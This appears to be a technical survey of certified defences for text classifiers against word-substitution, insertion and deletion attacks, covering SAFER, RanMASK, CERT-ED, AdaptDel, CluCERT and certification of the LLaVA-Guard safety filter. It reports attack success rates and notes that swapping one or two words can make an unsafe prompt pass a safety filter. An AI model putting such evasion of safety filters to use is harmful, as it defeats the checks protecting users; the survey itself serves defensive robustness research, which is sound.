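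Suppose the neighbour set of "good" is {good, decent, fine, nice} and that of "decent" is {decent, good, fine, adequate}. The sets share three of their four words, so their overlap is 0.75. Each word in a set is drawn with probability one quarter, so one can pair the random draws for "good" and "decent" so that they give the same word 75% of the time.

The same pairing works for a whole text, because SAFER draws each word independently. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the neighbour set of xᵢ and that of any word the attacker may put in its place. The copies of the original and of the attacked text then agree at every position with probability at least q₁q₂…q_L. Identical copies get identical labels, so only the remaining copies can change a vote share:

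|g(x̃,c) − g(x,c)| ≤ 1 − q₁q₂…q_L

At worst, the correct label y loses this amount and its closest rival gains it. A certificate therefore requires

g(x,y) − g(x,rival) > 2(1 − q₁q₂…q_L)

Ye and colleagues give a longer proof of this bound. They also prove that it is the best possible bound given only the two vote shares, because some classifier with the same shares would lose exactly that much.

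The table assumes an overlap of 0.98 for every word, with all the words open to change.

| Words in the text | Largest change in a vote share | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 1.96 |

A lead can't exceed 1, so no text of more than 34 words could be certified, even if every copy received the same label. If the attacker may change at most R words, only the R smallest overlaps enter the product, so longer texts could be certified.

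### How long reviews get certificates

Many IMDB reviews run to hundreds of words, yet SAFER certifies most of them, probably because of how it builds neighbour sets. Like full merging, it follows chains of synonyms. If a chain links fewer than 100 words, each word's neighbour set is the whole group, so the overlap is exactly 1 and swaps within the group cannot affect the vote. In larger groups, each word's neighbour set is the 100 group members with the most similar embeddings, and the overlaps can fall below 1. A 200-word review with 20 words from large groups, each with an overlap of 0.98, would again need a lead of only 0.66.

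For small groups of synonyms, SAFER is thus close to an encoder that merges them, except that it removes their differences by swapping them at random instead of giving them a shared code.

The proof also requires that interchangeable words have neighbour sets of equal size. If one set had four words and the other had those four plus four more, the draws would agree only half the time. SAFER's noise meets this condition because synonyms always belong to the same linked group.

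The limit of 100 words is a compromise. With a limit of 20, a convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 88.5% on IMDB but a certified accuracy of only 65.6%. With 100, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000, they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%, presumably because the random replacements destroyed too much of the meaning.

### What the stated confidence means

A text has far too many possible copies to classify them all, so SAFER draws 5,000 at random and counts the labels. The measured lead may be too high by chance. To allow for this, Ye and colleagues subtract

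2√((ln(1/δ) + ln N) / 2n)

where n is the number of copies, N is the number of labels and δ is the accepted risk of a false certificate. With 5,000 copies, two labels and δ = 0.01, the correction is 0.046. The text with 20 replaceable words then needs a measured lead of 0.71. Halving the correction would take four times as many copies.

The resulting 99% confidence applies to each text separately. If a text does not meet the condition for a certificate, the procedure will wrongly issue one at most 1% of the time. The expected number of false certificates among the 1,250 reviews in the IMDB test is therefore at most about 12, or one percentage point of certified accuracy.

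The guarantee covers the voting classifier, not the original one. A company that certified a text this way and then ran BERT only once on each incoming message would have no guarantee. The voting classifier can also make an error on a certified text, because the proof concerns exact vote shares, while a program in use estimates them from a sample. If an attack reduces the lead to almost nothing, the majority in a sample can be wrong.

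### SAFER's results in 2020

Ye and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB with BERT, which they believed was the first practically useful certified accuracy for a model of that size. Ordinary BERT correctly classified 91% of unaltered reviews and 20.1% of reviews attacked by TextFooler.

With a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.2% of the texts, while Jia and colleagues' interval bounds certified 79.7% in the same test. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER certified 24.9% and interval bounds certified 14.0%.

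This 79.7% is higher than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported for their own network. Ye and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they built their own synonym sets with a cutoff on the similarity of word embeddings, instead of using Jia and colleagues' filtered lists. The two numbers therefore measure robustness to different attacks. The tests also used different samples of reviews, but with samples of this size, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than five points.

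### Hiding words instead of replacing them

SAFER's guarantee depends on a synonym list, so an attacker who uses a different list can get around it. RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues, doesn't need a list. It makes many copies of the text, replaces a large, randomly chosen share of the words in each with a mask symbol, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. Its guarantee allows the attacker to replace a limited number of words with any other words.

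Suppose a text has n words, of which s stay visible, and the attacker changes d words. If all the changed words are hidden, the masked versions of the two texts are identical. The probability of this is

(n − d choose s) / (n choose s)

where "n choose s" is the number of ways to pick s words out of n. This fraction plays the part of the product of overlaps in SAFER, so the lead must exceed twice the difference between it and 1.

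In a 230-word review with 90% of the words hidden, two changed words are both hidden with probability 0.81, so certification requires a lead above 0.38. Six changes require a lead of about 0.95, and with seven no certificate is possible. This argument applies exactly to pure masking, because the masked text contains no information about the hidden words.

The perturbation set includes swaps between unrelated words of equal frequency, the kind in Bao and colleagues' theorem, but only a few at a time. In the idealised word pool described earlier, a permitted substitution could change up to 43% of the running words, or about 100 words in this review.

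A guarantee that covers more replacements is not always better. If it allows any replacement, a certified sentiment classifier must keep its label even when "terrible" becomes "wonderful".

### Inserted, deleted and reordered words

Adding a single word takes a text outside the perturbation sets of both SAFER and RanMASK. Some attacks do this, including CLARE and a version of BAE. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, set out to cover four operations, with a different kind of noise for each:

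- **Synonym swaps:** random replacements that favour the closest synonyms.
- **Reordering:** random changes of word order.
- **Insertion:** random numbers from a bell curve, added to the word embeddings.
- **Deletion:** randomly setting some of the embeddings to zero.

Zhang and colleagues derived a separate theorem for each operation and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across three datasets, with an LSTM and BERT. But the theorems measure an attack by how far it moves words and how much it changes their embeddings, which can differ greatly from the number of words edited.

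*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) showed how large the difference is. If an attacker deletes the first word of a ten-word text, the other nine words each move one place forward, and the empty place moves nine places to the end. The total movement is 18, but the Text-CRS guarantee for deletion can cover at most 10 in a text of this length, even when the vote is unanimous. It may cover the deletion of a word near the end, where fewer words move, but for texts of more than two words it can't guarantee the label against the deletion of one arbitrary word. Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about arbitrary insertions.

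CERT-ED makes each copy by deleting each word with probability p. It certifies an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

Random deletion works against insertions because it often removes the added word. With probability p the word disappears, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of the original. An insertion can therefore change a vote share by at most 1 − p. The same limit applies to a substitution, since deleting the changed word makes the two texts identical. Huang and colleagues prove that r substitutions are the worst case for any mixture of r edits, which gives the condition

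lead ≥ 2(1 − pʳ)

This is SAFER's rule with the deletion rate in place of the overlap. The proof assumes independent deletions at a fixed rate, which is the noise CERT-ED uses.

The condition limits the guarantee even for a perfect classifier. The table compares this limit with what CERT-ED achieved using RoBERTa on film reviews and emails. The median is the number of edits certified for the middle text in the test set.

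| Deletion rate | Most edits possible | IMDB: median edits certified | IMDB: clean accuracy | Spam: median edits certified | Spam: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 1 | 89.6% | 3 | 97.8% |
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 88.3% | 6 | 97.8% |
| 95% | 13 | 3 | 85.6% | 10 | 97.8% |
| 99% | 68 | 6 | 68.0% | 25 | 84.2% |

Deleting 95% of the words in an email barely harms spam detection, probably because many different words indicate spam. The sentiment of a film review, however, can depend on a single word such as "not". At a deletion rate of 90%, the median guarantee reaches the theoretical maximum for spam but covers only two edits for film reviews, which average 231 words. At its average rate, the PWWS attack would replace about nine words in a review of that length.

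RanMASK's median was also two words on IMDB when Huang and colleagues ran it with 90% of the words hidden. But CERT-ED's guarantee covers many more attacked texts, because it allows two edits of any kind, not only substitutions. CERT-ED also had higher clean accuracy at this setting, 88.3% against 86.9%. On short news stories, which average 38 words, RanMASK did better at the same setting, perhaps because its mask symbols preserve the text's length and the positions of the visible words.

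Attacks that exceed the certified distance often succeed. Under TextFooler, CERT-ED's accuracy on IMDB was 54.0%, compared with 8.0% for ordinary RoBERTa. The 54.0% may overstate CERT-ED's robustness, because Huang and colleagues stopped each attack after ten minutes and counted unfinished attacks as failed.

### Deleting more words from longer texts

The best deletion rate depends on the length of the text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the rate for long texts, so that roughly the same number of words remains. For example, an average of 23 words remain when a 230-word review loses 90% of its words or a 460-word review loses 95%. Raising the rate from 90% to 95% increases the largest possible guarantee against substitutions from 6 words to 13.

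The proof for CERT-ED does not cover this change. Inserting or deleting words changes the length of the text, so the original and the attacked text have different deletion rates. Huang and colleagues derived new bounds that compare the two rates. Their program checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total, and stops at the first total for which it cannot guarantee the label. The theorem is stated for rates that depend on length, so it applies to the method.

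On four datasets, AdaptDel and a version with rates tuned to groups of texts of similar length increased the average certified distance by more than 50% over the earlier methods. The gains were largest for long texts. Clean accuracy fell by no more than two points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning.

### Large language models

Voting suits commercial language models because it needs no access to their weights. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied it to ChatGPT-3.5 as follows:

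- Ask a language model which words matter most, and drop the others.
- Choose some of the remaining words at random and replace them with synonyms. Make 1,000 copies this way.
- Group the copies by meaning and keep only the largest group.
- Take the vote, and use the masking formula to calculate how many word changes the label can survive.

The reported average was 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news stories and 1.16 on mathematical word problems. RanMASK's averages in the same test were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

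These numbers are not valid certificates, because the method does not use the noise that the proof describes. The proof assumes that if all the attacker's changes fall on hidden words, the original and the attacked text lead to identical copies. This would be true if the replacements depended only on the visible words, but CluCERT replaces each hidden word with a synonym of that word. If an attacker changes "dull" to "loud" and the program hides that word, the original might get "tedious" and the attacked text "noisy". The copies then differ, and the classifier may label them differently.

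Other steps also lack a proof. The formula contains a factor for the worst effect of an attacked word that stays visible. Wang and colleagues replace this unknown factor with the winning label's vote share, assuming the two are approximately equal. If the share is 0.8, the lead needed for a certificate shrinks by a fifth. The confidence calculation also requires a random sample of all the copies, but the largest group of copies is no longer one. The guarantee counts changes to the shortened text, but an attack on the full text could change which words the language model keeps.

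SelfDenoise, an earlier method by Ji and colleagues, uses a language model to fill in the hidden words from the visible ones. This step is compatible with the masking proof because the model never receives the hidden words. CluCERT is about 6.8 times faster, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead, but that change breaks the proof.

CluCERT may still be a useful defence. In tests with Vicuna, an open language model, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 41.3% of film reviews against CluCERT and 52.3% against RanMASK. On news stories, the rates were 29.8% and 47.1%.

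### Text and images together

Some safety filters judge text and images together, and a harmless sentence beside a harmless picture can make a hateful meme. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derived a guarantee against an attacker who changes both. Certifying the text and the image separately doesn't provide this guarantee, because an attack that stays within the limit for each may still succeed by changing both at once.

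The experiment used LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier built on a model that reads text and images. The attacker may append tokens to the text and alter the image by a limited distance. The voting classifier randomly replaces a quarter of the appended tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the image, which a second program then cleans up before classification. The theorem assumes that the text noise and image noise are independent, as they are in the experiment. It still applies with the cleaning step, because that step uses only the noisy image and so counts as part of the classifier.

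On examples where at least one method gave a useful guarantee, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 3.26 for a certificate covering text alone. When an attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

The guarantee applies only to "unsafe" verdicts. The filter raises an alarm if more than 0.0046% of the copies look unsafe, rather than requiring a majority, so with 10,000 copies a single "unsafe" vote is enough. This low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to suppress an alarm, but it also creates a risk of false alarms, which the certificate does not protect against.

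### The cost in model calls

An ordinary classifier runs once per text. The methods above need thousands of runs to produce one certificate:

| Method | Model | Copies per text | Stated confidence | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | BERT | 5,000 | 99% | not given |
| RanMASK, run by Huang and colleagues | RoBERTa | 5,000 | 95% | 13.3 seconds |
| CERT-ED | RoBERTa | 5,000 | 95% | 3.3 seconds |
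| CluCERT | ChatGPT-3.5 | 1,000 | 95%, without a valid proof | not given |
| Hybrid smoothing | LLaVA-Guard | 10,000 | 99% | about 500 seconds |

The times for RanMASK and CERT-ED are for IMDB reviews. CERT-ED is faster because its copies are shorter. It uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 new ones to certify it, so a company that wanted only the label could skip the second batch. Even then, screening a million messages a day would take a billion runs of the classifier.

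Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, mention this drawback as a reason to look for alternatives. They studied classification by the open models Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B when prompts contain typing errors or unusual formatting. Such changes can shift a model's average output in a consistent direction, and Zhou and colleagues correct for the shift by adjusting the model itself. Their guarantees cover how far the output is likely to move under random changes, but not under an attacker who tries many changes and keeps the most damaging one.
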